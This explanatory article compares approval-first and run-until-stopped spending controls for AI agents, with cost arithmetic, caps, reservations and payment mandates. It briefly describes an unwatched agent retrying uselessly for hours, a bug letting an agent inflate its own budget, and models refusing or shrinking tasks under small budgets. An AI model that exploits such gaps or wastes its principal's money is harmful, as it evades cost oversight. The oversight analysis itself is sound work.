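# Approving an AI agent's budget in advance or letting it run until stopped

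## What are the two designs, and what does an agent spend?

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop to finish a task, for example to read a file, search the web or run a program. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent works for and that bears the cost. The total cost is hard to know before the task ends, because the agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Builders have two basic ways to control spending. Under an estimate-then-approve budget, the agent or the software around it estimates the cost and may not spend until the principal agrees. Under a run-until-interrupted design, the agent starts at once and keeps acting until it finishes, decides to give up, or is stopped by a person or an automatic limit.

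For example, a developer at a small company might need to replace an outdated software library, a package of ready-made code that the company's product calls, with its successor. This means changing about 400 files and then getting the company's automated tests to pass again. The developer might give the job to an agent at six in the evening and go home, hoping to find it done at eight the next morning, with nobody watching for most of those fourteen hours.

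### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle inside Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The software sends the model the task, standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model replies with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both. The software runs those tools and sends back the results, and the model decides what to do next. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and that final reply is the answer.

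This is expensive because each request to the model has to carry the whole conversation so far. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* follows one small job, the repair of a failing test, through five requests. The first holds the instructions and the user's message, and the model replies with a call to read the test file. The second repeats all of that and adds the file. The third adds the code under test, the fourth an edit to that code, and the fifth the output of a fresh test run. The model then writes a short summary and stops, having received the opening instructions five times.

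Companies define "turn" differently, which matters when setting a limit in turns. Anthropic uses it to mean one round trip between the model and its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's programming agent, defines it as everything from a user's message to the agent's final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. "Request" is a safer term for a single call to the model.

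### A worked bill

Providers charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of a word. Input tokens are what the model reads, and output tokens are what it writes. Output costs about five times as much because the model can read many input tokens at once but has to write one token at a time. Anthropic also bills the model's private reasoning as output.

Providers can also discount repeated input through prompt caching. If a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can reuse the computation it stored and charge a fraction of the input price for those tokens. This suits an agent's conversation well, since each request repeats the previous one and adds something at the end.

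Suppose a provider charges $6 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million cached input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. (The prices are invented, and they leave out the surcharge that some providers add for storing text in the cache.) An agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and task description. At each request it writes 500 tokens, and the tool it calls returns 1,500, so the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a time. If *S* is the starting length, *d* the growth per request and *n* the number of requests, the total input is

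*nS* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of *n*. An agent sends 290,000 input tokens over ten requests and 11.9 million over a hundred, about 41 times as many.

| | 10 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| New input at $6 per million | 38,000 tokens, $0.23 | 218,000 tokens, $1.31 |
| Cached input at $0.60 per million | 252,000 tokens, $0.15 | 11,682,000 tokens, $7.01 |
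| Output at $30 per million | 5,000 tokens, $0.15 | 50,000 tokens, $1.50 |
| Total | $0.53 | $9.82 |

The longer run costs more than eighteen times as much as the shorter one. Request 2 costs about 4 cents and request 100 about 16, even though the agent does the same amount of new work in each. Without caching, the hundred requests would have cost $72.90.

Bolin acknowledges that the data an agent sends grows quadratically, but adds that successful caching makes the model's computation linear. The bill still grows somewhat faster than linearly because cached tokens aren't free, and how much faster depends on the discount. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal input price for most models and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. At a fortieth, the hundred requests in the example would cost only about eleven times as much as the ten. Even with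 a discount, cached history can be the largest cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this in every phase of coding work in a case study of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Waiting for approval can also add to the cost, because cached text expires. By default, Anthropic keeps it for five minutes after its last use. If the agent in the example asks permission after fifty requests and waits more than five minutes for an answer, its next request has to process about 118,000 tokens of history at the full input price. The delay adds 64 cents, more than the cost of the whole ten-request run. An approval gate, where the run waits for a person's yes or no, is therefore cheapest before the agent has built up much history.

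Every model has a maximum length of text it can handle at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the software usually replaces the older history with a summary, which is called compaction. This makes later requests cheaper, but the model has to read the long conversation once more to summarise it, and the summary may leave out early details.

### Spending that the token bill leaves out

An agent can spend more than tokens. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an internal budget, which the model's computation uses up, from an external budget, which its actions commit in the world. They study external budgets in a simulated warehouse they built, where an agent makes twelve rounds of purchasing decisions over 24 weeks under limits on dollars, time and storage space. Buying more stock can raise revenue but takes up storage space, and drawing on credit raises the cash balance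 now but requires repayments later. An external budget is thus often several linked amounts, which a single dollar figure may describe poorly.

One of the two budgets can also grow without the other. The agent migrating the library might rent a server to run the company's tests. The tool call that orders the server costs a few cents in tokens, but the server's hourly charges then continue whether or not the model does anything. A token limit would not count those charges. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a budget that covers model tokens and explicitly excludes separately charged tools, storage and other fees.

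An agent also uses its principal's attention, which isn't billed. Reading an estimate takes time, as does recovering from the interruption. Watching a run can easily take longer. A comparison that counts only dollars will make the design that requires more of the principal's attention look better than it is.

### The two designs as procedures

An estimate-then-approve budget works like this:

1. The principal states the task.
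2. The agent or its software examines the task and projects a cost, as a figure or a range.
3. The run waits at an approval gate.
4. The principal accepts the projection, changes the task or the amount, or refuses.
5. After a yes, the agent works within the approved amount. If it needs more, it returns to step 2.

Step 2 uses some of the budget, because an agent has to read some of the code before it can say anything useful about the job. In practice, "may not spend" means that the agent may spend only what it needs to make the estimate.

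A run-until-interrupted design moves the decision to the other end:

1. The principal states the task and may set a limit.
2. The agent starts work.
3. As the run goes on, the software checks for a reason to stop: a final answer, a limit, or a person pressing a button.
4. With no such reason, the agent takes another step.
5. When the run stops, the principal finds out what it achieved and what it cost.

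The limit in step 1 is optional. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the maximum number of turns and the maximum cost both default to "no limit", although Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in regular service.

| | Estimate-then-approve budget | Run-until-interrupted design |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the limit? | The agent or its software proposes it; the principal decides | The principal or an administrator, or nobody |
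| When does the check happen? | Before the work, and again if the agent needs more | During the work |
| What happens at the limit? | The agent asks for more and waits | The run halts, possibly halfway through a change |
| What happens if the principal says nothing? | The work does not start | The work and the spending continue |

The last row matters most for a job that runs overnight. A principal may not respond because they are asleep, in a meeting, or never received the notification. Without a response, an agent on an estimate-then-approve budget does not go ahead, while a run-until-interrupted agent continues.

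For the library migration, suppose the agent reads the code for twenty minutes and asks for $40 at 6:20. The developer left at 6:05 and doesn't see the request until eight the next morning. The migration is delayed by a night because nobody was there to approve the budget with one click.

Now suppose the agent starts without waiting for approval. It may finish by midnight, when an agent whose approval request went unanswered would still be waiting. But at two in the morning, a service that the tests depend on might go down, and then no edit can make them pass. If the agent keeps trying, with one request every thirty seconds and a history that compaction holds near 200,000 tokens, each request costs about 15 cents at the invented prices. By eight it has made 720 requests and spent about $106 without making progress. A rented test server at $2 an hour adds $12. Waiting for approval would have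 limited the loss to whatever the delay costs, but an unwatched run has no spending limit unless somebody sets one.

Lack of approval can also block an action without stopping the spending. In the default mode of Anthropic's toolkit, a tool call that no rule allows goes to an approval function, and if the developer has not supplied one, the software refuses the call. The model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries something else or reports that it cannot proceed. Each further attempt sends another request with the whole history attached, so blocking actions does not by itself limit spending. Spending can also continue while the screen is idle, because a scheduled task in Claude Code fires at its set interval and sends the full conversation each time.

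### Most products mix the two

Anthropic's ultrareview, a cloud service in which a group of agents looks for bugs in a proposed change, is close to a pure estimate-then-approve budget. A dialog shows the review's scope and estimated cost, typically $5 to $25, and nothing starts until the user confirms. The user can still stop the review early. If it is a paid review, the user pays only for the part that ran but gets no partial findings.

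More often, the user approves a plan that doesn't include a price. In Claude Code, a user can have the agent propose an approach for approval, and can later press Escape to stop it while it works. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar design, with one key that switches between planning first and approving everything automatically. Approving a plan may prevent expensive work in the wrong direction, but the user still doesn't know how much the approved work will cost. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked for such an estimate in the forum thread *Pre-execution cost estimate / confirmation for expensive operations*. Cursor replied that an exact estimate was technically hard but a rough one was possible in principle, and pointed to the product's spending limits.

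Some approval gates open automatically if the user doesn't respond. Devin, a programming agent from Cognition, shows the user a plan and by default waits thirty seconds before going ahead, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*. The user has to click "Wait for my approval" to make it wait for an answer. Google's agent Jules also approves its own plan on a timer if the user navigates away, so there is "no need to babysit", according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Without a response, both products behave as run-until-interrupted designs with a short pause at the start, and the pause gives no control to a developer who has already gone home.

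Other products have different rules for what the agent does when no one responds to its plan. An earlier release of Devin, as Cognition described it, waited for approval when the agent was unsure of its plan and otherwise proceeded. Google uses a second agent to criticise plans that no human will review, and its *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this cut the rate of failed tasks by 9.5%. The second agent improves the plans, but its review does not amount to a principal's consent to the cost.

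A spending limit can let an agent work without a reply until it reaches a cap, then make it wait for one. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes sessions on Anthropic's platform that pause at the cap, with their files and conversation intact, until someone raises it. With a $40 cap, the agent could have worked on the library all evening without asking, and the fault at two in the morning would have used little more than what remained of the $40 in tokens. Charges for the rented test server, which don't count toward the cap, would have continued until somebody shut it down.

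## How does an agent get a budget approved before it spends?

Suppose the developer had seen the agent's $40 request and clicked yes before going home. The agent would still need software to keep its spending within $40 over hundreds of requests to the model. A full approval cycle therefore includes bookkeeping as well as consent:

1. The agent or its software projects the cost.
2. The software shows the projection to the principal.
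3. The principal approves an amount.
4. Before each paid request, the software reserves the most that the request could cost.
5. The agent makes the request.
6. The software records the actual cost.
7. It returns the unused part of the reservation to the budget.
8. If the balance cannot cover the next request, the run stops or the agent asks for more.

The principal may have to act only once, at step 3, while steps 4 to 7 repeat for every request with nobody watching. The principal wants to know what the whole job will probably cost, which depends on how many requests the agent makes. The software needs an upper limit on the cost of one request, which is much easier to work out.

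### What the principal says yes to

An approval can cover a whole run, a plan or a single paid call. An agent with $40 approved for a whole migration can divide the money among the steps as it likes, and may waste some of it. Approving a plan, as in Claude Code, settles the steps but not their cost.

Approval of a single call comes latest, when the most is known. The agent might ask just before it rents the test server, after finding that the price is $2 an hour. But somebody has to be available to answer, and approving an hourly rate doesn't set a total unless the approval includes an end time.

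*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents in which every operation must meet several conditions, including a permission for the resource and enough budget. A missing permission blocks the operation even if the budget is sufficient and a person has approved it. Under such rules, an agent with $40 unspent could not rent a server unless someone had given it permission to rent servers.

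The software also has to keep the agent from approving its own requests. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring what agents may do in a session, the model can request a step that needs approval, but only a function supplied by the application can approve or reject it. The application's developer chooses whether a person makes that decision.

### Asking only above a threshold

fal, a platform that hosts models for generating images and video, has an agent that asks for confirmation only when two conditions both hold. The projected cost of the current turn, including the new job, has to exceed the user's safety cap, and the user must have turned confirmation on for that type of media. All other jobs start automatically.

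An agent cannot get past the cap by splitting the work into many small jobs, because the projection covers the whole turn. With a $5 cap and videos estimated at 80 cents each, the agent could start the first six without asking the user. The seventh would bring the total to $5.60 and trigger an approval alert. The agent cannot submit anything further in that chat until the user answers.

fal bases the estimate on the model's price and the cost of past requests. It quotes a high percentile of those past costs, so the actual cost is usually lower, but it can exceed the estimate. If fal used the 95th percentile, for example, about one request in twenty would cost more than the estimate, even if future requests resembled past ones.

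Jobs of unknown cost start without confirmation. This is a serious gap, because a user may most want a warning when nobody can say what a job will cost. The chat's spending display shows that some jobs have no price yet, but only after they have started. Treating an unknown cost as above the cap would close the gap, but users would be interrupted more often and might answer less carefully.

### A two-cent budget, step by step

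OpenAI's spending controller, which the company published as example code in August 2026, handles the bookkeeping. Its example is a customer's question about when an order will arrive. The application gives the agent $0.02 to answer it, at invented prices. Before each request, the controller calculates

worst-case cost = (input tokens × highest input price + output limit × output price) / 1,000,000

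with prices in dollars per million tokens. The controller gets an exact count of the input tokens from a separate request to OpenAI. It doesn't know how much of the input will qualify for the cache discount, so it assumes the highest of the input prices, which here is the one for writing text to the cache. It doesn't know how long the reply will be either, so it assumes that the reply will reach the output limit of 250 tokens.

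| | Reserved before the first reply | Charged after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input at $4 per million | none | 300 tokens, $0.0012 |
| Cached input at $2 per million | none | 400 tokens, $0.0008 |
| Input written to the cache at $8 per million | 1,200 tokens, $0.0096 | 500 tokens, $0.0040 |
| Output at $20 per million | 250 tokens, $0.0050 | 200 tokens, $0.0040 |
| Total | $0.0146 | $0.0100 |

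The first reply costs $0.01, so the controller returns $0.0046 of the reservation and the balance is $0.01. The agent then tries to write a second version, which could again cost up to $0.0146. That is more than the balance, so the controller stops the run before sending the request.

If the second reply had cost the same as the first, it would have fitted the budget exactly. The principal would still have to add $0.0046 to let it go ahead, and would probably get that money back. A request for more money can therefore be for a reserve that the agent isn't expected to spend. A useful approval message would give both the likely cost and the amount the software has to hold. OpenAI's controller only returns an insufficient-budget error, so the application has to provide that message.

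Another option is to shrink the request until it fits. *Concordat* limits the next reply to the number of tokens left in the budget. This would hardly help in OpenAI's example, because the input alone could take $0.0096 of the remaining cent, leaving enough for 20 tokens of output, about one short sentence.

### The price of caution

The gap between the reservation and the actual cost can be much wider in a long run. The agent in the earlier worked bill pays $6 per million input tokens, or $0.60 when they are cached, and $30 per million output tokens. Its 51st request carries 120,000 input tokens, of which 118,000 are probably in the cache. The request could cost up to 84 cents if nothing is cached and the agent reaches its output limit of 4,000 tokens. If the cache works and the agent writes its usual 500 tokens, the request costs about 10 cents. With 80 cents left, the agent could not reserve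 the full 84 cents and would have to stop, even though it could probably have afforded several more requests.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured how much different estimators set aside for a request. The default estimator calculates a token count from the request's length in bytes, then doubles it for Anthropic's models. The doubling is hardly excessive, because on one kind of input, nested tool descriptions, the original count was too low by a factor of 1.88.

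| Estimator | Reserved, as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Static, from length in bytes | 4 to 6 | negligible |
| Adaptive | 2.11 (median) | negligible |
| Direct token count | about 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.94 to 1.75 seconds |

The static figure averaged 6.20 across 5,190 calls, but its median was only 2.51, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raise the mean. The direct count comes close to the actual cost but needs an extra network request each time. Over a hundred requests, that adds roughly one and a half to three minutes, which hardly matters in an overnight run but would irritate someone waiting in a chat. An exact input count doesn't always give a tight reservation, either. OpenAI's controller counts tokens directly and still reserved 1.46 times the cost of the first reply, because the cache discount and the length of the reply were still unknown.

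Over-reservation stops runs early. In a live test with a $0.05 cap, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 small tasks and refused the other 18 after spending $0.0404, leaving almost a fifth of the budget unused. Over-reservation also ties up money if the principal pays in advance, whereas on an account billed afterwards a reservation is only an entry in the software's records. Khan calculates that a prepaid service running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents would tie up $3,000 a day under the static estimator.

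A worst-case estimate also has to allow for failure. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns tasks an agent does repeatedly into ordinary programs, which are far cheaper to run. Before running such a program, the system reserves enough for the program and for a full agent run in case the program fails. Before trying to create one, it reserves the estimated cost of success or of failure, whichever is larger. With one of the models tested, the median failed attempt used 1.7 million tokens, weighted by price, compared with 259,000 for the median success. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, but a reservation based only on successful attempts would have been too small.

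### Two requests, one balance

Agents often make several requests at once, for example when one agent hands parts of a job to others. Suppose two replies could each cost $0.0146 and the budget holds $0.02. If both requests check the balance before either reserves anything, both will pass. OpenAI's controller prevents this with a lock, which lets only one request at a time check the balance and reserve from it. The first reservation leaves $0.0054, and the second request fails the check.

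Khan tested the problem with three agents sharing a budget of 0.06 cents. Without a lock, all three went ahead in each of 30 trials and together spent 0.069 cents. With a lock and reservations, no trial exceeded the budget, but only one of the three agents could work because each had to reserve 0.031 cents, even though two calls would have cost only 0.046 cents. Khan used settings that made the model's output nearly identical each time, so the trials show that the fault can occur but not how often it occurs in practice.

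Dividing the money beforehand also prevents double spending. When an agent in *Concordat* hands work to another, the software takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget. Even this simple arithmetic can go wrong: version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving some away. (The next version fixed this.)

Fixed shares can also be too small to use. When Khan split 0.06 cents among three agents, each received 0.02 cents, which was less than it needed to reserve, so none could start. When the total was 0.1 cents, all three finished their calls within the budget.

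This kind of lock works only inside one running program. If agents on several machines share a budget, they need to check the balance and reserve part of it in a single operation on a common record.

### When the actual cost is unclear

The software can return unused money only if it can determine what the request cost. If the connection drops, the provider may still finish the reply and bill for it, so OpenAI's controller permanently blocks the run and keeps the reservation in place. It also blocks the run if a reply has no token count, comes from an unexpected model, or costs more than the amount reserved. Automatic retries have to be off because a retry could add a second charge under the same reservation.

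After a dropped connection, keeping the reservation would be enough to protect the budget, because it already covers the worst case. Blocking the whole run is stricter, and makes sense when the reply came from a different model, since the prices used for every later reservation may then be wrong. But if a dropped connection also blocks the run, one network fault could end the overnight migration with most of the $40 unspent.

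If an operation had started before a crash but no result came back, Zhang's system is not allowed to assume that nothing happened or simply repeat the operation. This matters even more for purchases, where a repeat could place a second order.

The reported cost can also be wrong. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it charged, which the software could not detect. Of 1,000 sessions, 666 went over their caps, with a mean excess of 13.9%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Checking the records against the actual bill after every third call cut the mean excess to 22.9%.

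### Hidden reasoning tokens

A worst-case reservation depends on the output limit covering everything the provider bills as output, including the model's private reasoning. Khan argues that the limit does not bound this reasoning, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. If so, a reservation that covers only the visible answer could be far too small. Allowing for the reasoning can make the reservation far too large, and Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on work of this kind.

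For OpenAI's models, Khan's claim is too broad. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the output limit in its current interface counts reasoning and the visible answer together, so the formula can still give an upper limit. Choosing the output limit is difficult because, if it is low, the model may use all of it on reasoning, and the principal pays for a reply with no visible text. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. At the controller's example price of $20 per million tokens, that alone would reserve 50 cents, 25 times the budget for the customer's question.

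A billing fault can make a request cost more than its token limit should allow, even when the model obeys the limit. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's developer forum reported in the thread *Gpt-5.6* that the new model stopped at the limit they had set, but OpenAI counted and charged for far more tokens. One request with a limit of 16,384 tokens returned no answer and a reported output of 273,250 tokens. Another user sent an identical request with a limit of 4,096 tokens to two models priced alike, and paid 12 cents for GPT-5.5 and 56 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's support staff passed the reports to a specialist team.

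OpenAI's controller would have blocked a run after the first such reply, because the reported output exceeded the limit, but the charge would already have gone through. A single charge can be large. In a second thread, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a user reported paying about $250 for one query with a limit of 128,000 output tokens.

### Approving a basket or approving limits

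When an agent buys something, the seller and the payment companies also need to know that its principal agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a specification for showing them this. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed digital documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for that basket. Working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing to standardise AP2.

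If the user is present, the agent fills the basket, the merchant signs it, and the user then sees the finished purchase and approves it. A digital fingerprint ties the approval to that exact basket, so the agent cannot use the approval for a different one. The approval screen has to run on predictable software with no language model, which keeps the agent from misdescribing the purchase when the user approves it.

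A user who will be away approves limits in advance. The agent later fills a basket and signs for it, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists what a user can restrict, including the price range, the sellers, the payment dates, the number of repeat purchases and the total spent across them. In its example, the user allows up to $200 at one merchant for one hour, and the agent makes a $199 purchase.

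A user who approves the basket knows exactly what they will get and what it will cost, but has to come back after the agent has finished shopping, when the price may have changed. If the user approves limits instead, the agent can buy at once, but it can make any purchase that meets those limits. Under a $200 ceiling, the agent does not have to look for the same thing at $150, and it can make a poor choice at $199 unless the user thought to rule that out.

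Limits approved in advance can also be combined with the user's approval of a specific purchase. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant that cannot tell whether a purchase meets a limit can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished basket. AP2 also guards against double spending. After an agent presents a purchase under a set of limits, it may not present another until it receives a rejection of the first.

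The developer could approve limits for the migration too. Before leaving at 6:05, they could allow up to $40 in tokens and one $2-an-hour test server that shuts down automatically at 8:00 the next morning. The server would then cost at most $28, and the agent would not need an answer at 6:20.

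## How is a running agent stopped, and what does it spend past the limit?

With the limits approved at 6:05, the agent can start the migration while the developer is on the way home. The run can end when the agent decides that it has finished or cannot go on, when a person interrupts it, or when its spending reaches a hard cap, a limit that software outside the model enforces. Spending may continue for a time after any of these events. The amount an agent spends between reaching a cap and stopping is the overshoot.

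### Where each check sits

An agent can end its own run with any reply by not requesting a tool. When it stops this way, it can leave the work in a sensible state and write a closing message. But this depends on the model's judgement. The agent that kept trying to pass the tests while a service was down could have stopped at any of its 720 requests.

A person can interrupt the agent from outside its loop, even while the model is writing or a tool is running. The software then abandons whatever was in progress. Edits the agent has already saved remain, but an interrupted command may be only partly complete.

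Software usually enforces a hard cap between requests, sending the next one only if the cost so far is below the cap. A request already in progress finishes, so the agent's files and conversation survive, but the agent may be stopped before it writes a summary.

| | Agent's own decision | Person's interrupt | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the check? | In every reply | Outside the loop, at any moment | Usually between requests |
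| What happens to work in progress? | The agent finishes it | The software abandons it | The current request finishes |
| What survives? | Files, history and a closing message | Files and history, perhaps with a command half done | Files and history, often without a summary |
| What can go wrong? | The agent stops too early or never | Nobody is watching | The cap stops useful work, or allows waste until the money runs out |

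Time limits can work the same way. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time for agents that run on the company's software. The software checks all three between turns and does not interrupt a tool that has already started. If the library's tests hung for three hours, a 15-minute limit would take effect only after the tests ended.

### How far spending runs past a cap

Suppose the software sends a request whenever the recorded total is below the cap. An agent working alone was still under the cap when it sent its last request, so its overshoot is less than the cost of that request. If *k* agents share the cap, each may have a request in flight when the total crosses it. The overshoot is then at most the sum of those costs:

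overshoot ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ

Anthropic's *Session budgets* states the same limit for the company's cloud agents: one model request per thread, where each agent in a session has its own thread. In the worked bill from earlier, the hundredth request carries 218,000 input tokens. If agents reach their shared cap at that point, the most they can overshoot is:

| | One agent | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
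| The cache works and each reply has 500 tokens | $0.16 | $3.13 |
| Nothing is cached and each reply has 4,000 tokens | $1.43 | $28.56 |

With a $40 cap, the worst of these cases would take the total to almost $69. The formula does not include the size of the cap, so the same overshoot matters more when the cap is small. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens, with up to 128,000 tokens in a reply. A reply of that length would cost $6.40, so a session with a 50-cent cap could in principle end near $7. In Anthropic's own example, however, a session with a 50-cent cap stops at 53 cents.

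Reserving the worst-case cost before each request avoids the overshoot, but it can stop the run with money left over.

The formula also assumes that all the agents count against the same total. Microsoft found a bug that broke this assumption in TokenOps, its system for controlling what a run costs. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs, and each kept its own count in memory. Each could therefore spend $2 under a $2 cap on the whole run, and every local check passed. Microsoft fixed the bug by making both agents use one shared record. Docker makes agents share a budget for the same reason, since a run could otherwise multiply its limit by starting more agents.

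### How far it runs past a person's reaction

When a person has to stop the run, the extra spending depends on time:

extra spending = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ᵣ)

Here *r* is the spending rate, *t*ₙ is how long it takes someone to notice that the run should stop, and *t*ᵣ is how long they take to stop it. The stuck migration agent makes two requests a minute at 14.7 cents each, so it spends about 29 cents a minute, or $17.64 an hour.

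| Who is watching? | Time until the run stops | One agent | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the screen | 2 minutes | $0.59 | $12 |
| Someone who looks once an hour | 30 minutes on average | $8.82 | $176 |
| Nobody from two until eight | 6 hours | $106 | $2,117 |

A cap checked between requests would limit the same agent's overshoot to less than 15 cents, even if no one was awake. But the software cannot detect that the agent is stuck. If the agent had spent $20 of its $40 when the test service went down, it could waste the other $20 over the next 68 minutes. Someone watching the screen could have stopped it after it had wasted 59 cents.

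### A ten-cent cap

Anthropic released session budgets in August 2026. A user sets a cap when creating a session, and the platform counts tokens, web searches and the session's running time against it. The platform calculates spending at public list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap while the actual bill is still below it.

Avilla demonstrated the feature with an agent assigned to write a report on the market for software-monitoring tools. Avilla deliberately set the cap too low, at $0.10. The agent made 11 tool calls in about 14 seconds of running time and stopped at $0.12. It had not written any of the report, but its files and conversation were intact. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumed without a new instruction, finished the report and stopped at $1.83.

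The agent overshot its cap by about two cents, which is 20% of the cap but hardly any money. At the same spending rate, a person who took half a minute to react would have let the agent spend another 26 cents.

Raising a cap that an agent has reached approves more spending, as accepting an estimate at the start would. Avilla's change allowed another $4.88. The person raising the cap knows what the agent has spent and can look at its work so far, but doesn't get an estimate of what the rest will cost. Here, the first 12 cents would have been a poor guide, since the whole job cost 15 times as much. Raising the cap in small steps risks less money each time but may mean answering many more requests.

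The person who requests the work may not be the one who can approve the spending. In Claude Tag, a product that takes requests in message threads, the agent stops at the spending limit and tells the requester that it could not finish. The requester can then ask an administrator to raise the limit, according to Anthropic.

Avilla suggests that a supervising program could receive an automatic notice when a session reaches its cap and decide whether to raise the cap. If the program always raises it, there is no longer any real approval, and the cap only produces a notification.

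Docker's agent stops at its limit without offering to continue, and the user has to edit a configuration file to raise the limit. Docker wants users to change the limit deliberately, not by clicking through a dialog. However, the software keeps its count only in memory, so restarting the server resets the count even if the user resumes a stored conversation. A restart can therefore give the agent a second full budget without anyone approving it.

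A user can raise or lower Anthropic's cap at any time, as long as it stays above what the session has already spent. Removing the cap is permanent, because a session without a budget can't be given one later. For scheduled jobs, the platform copies the cap to each new session, so an agent that runs every night with a $20 cap could spend about $600 in a month without exceeding it.

### A limit that the model can read

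A hard cap can stop an agent mid-job because the agent has no information about how much money is left. An advisory budget gives the model a limit it should stay within but can exceed. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget measured in tokens. The platform inserts a countdown into the conversation, and the model uses it to decide what to do first and when to wrap up.

In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems:

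| Request | New tool results | Tokens the model writes | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

The agent uses 19,000 tokens of its budget. The countdown includes the model's private reasoning but counts each piece of text only once, even though the agent resends the whole history with every request.

This makes the countdown easy to follow but a poor measure of money. By the same method, the ten-request run in the worked bill would use 18,500 tokens of budget and the hundred-request run 198,500, about 11 times as many. The longer run costs more than 18 times as much, because the principal also pays for repeated history. A principal therefore cannot convert a dollar limit into a token budget by dividing it by the price of a token.

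Anthropic calls the budget a soft hint. The model may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it, and Anthropic gives no maximum for the excess. A separate limit caps the output of each request, but not the run's total. Some flexibility could be useful for the migration. An agent that has renamed a function in 30 of the 40 places where it appears should probably finish the other ten, because the program won't work until it does.

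A small budget can also change what the agent attempts. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that if the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, greatly reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. Its example is a 20,000-token budget, the minimum allowed, for several hours of programming. A principal who sees only the refusal might conclude that the model can't do the work, so Anthropic recommends raising the budget before changing other settings.

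Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by running typical tasks without one, recording how many tokens each uses, and starting at the 99th percentile. About one in a hundred of those tasks would have exceeded that limit, so the budget would mostly affect unusually long runs.

As of December 2026, task budgets are available in beta on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and several older models. Claude Sonnet 5, which Avilla's demonstration used, does not support them. Neither does Claude Code or Managed Agents, the service that offers session budgets, so a developer can't combine Anthropic's countdown with its enforced session cap. To have both, they would have to use the basic model interface and build the hard cap themselves.

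### Goals and shared budgets in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a goal mode for work that may take many turns. Codex normally answers and waits, but when it has a goal, it compares the result with the target and starts another turn if the work isn't done. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, it continues until it succeeds, reaches a budget limit or meets an obstacle that needs the user, or until the user pauses, interrupts or clears the goal.

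OpenAI recommends that a goal include evidence of success and a condition for giving up. The developer could ask Codex to replace the library in all 400 files, show that the tests pass, and stop with a report if the test service is unavailable. The last instruction could have prevented the six wasted hours if the model had recognised the fault.

Codex starts another turn only if the goal is active and within budget, no other work is under way and no message from the user is waiting. If an automatic turn makes no tool call, Codex does not start the next one automatically. This stops an agent that only writes about the task, but it would not stop the stuck migration agent, which keeps calling tools. The model can mark a goal complete if the evidence supports it, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it.

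When Codex reaches its budget limit, it should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and name the next useful step. Willison (2026) noted in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the feature seems to work mainly through prompts that the software adds at the end of a turn, including one for the budget limit. Stopping this way therefore depends partly on the model following an instruction, and writing the summary uses some more tokens.

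A Codex turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so a check made only between turns could come very late. OpenAI has also built a token budget that several agents share and that can end a turn early. The developer rka-oai (2026) describes it as a soft boundary in *abort turns when rollout budgets expire*. Each agent adds its token use to a common record. When the budget runs out, the other agents get no signal, so each can finish its current response and stops when the software next records its use. The overshoot is about one response per agent, as in the formula above.

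OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file, lists this shared budget as under development and off by default. When a user turns it on, the agents receive a reminder each time they use another tenth of the budget, so the feature combines a hard limit with an advisory one. By default, input and output tokens count equally, although their prices differ. Users can weight them differently to bring the count closer to the actual cost.

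### Steering before halting

A user can also correct a Codex goal while it runs. OpenAI suggests sending follow-up messages, for example to rule out an approach, and asking for progress reports in a side chat so that the main work can continue, but both require someone to be watching.

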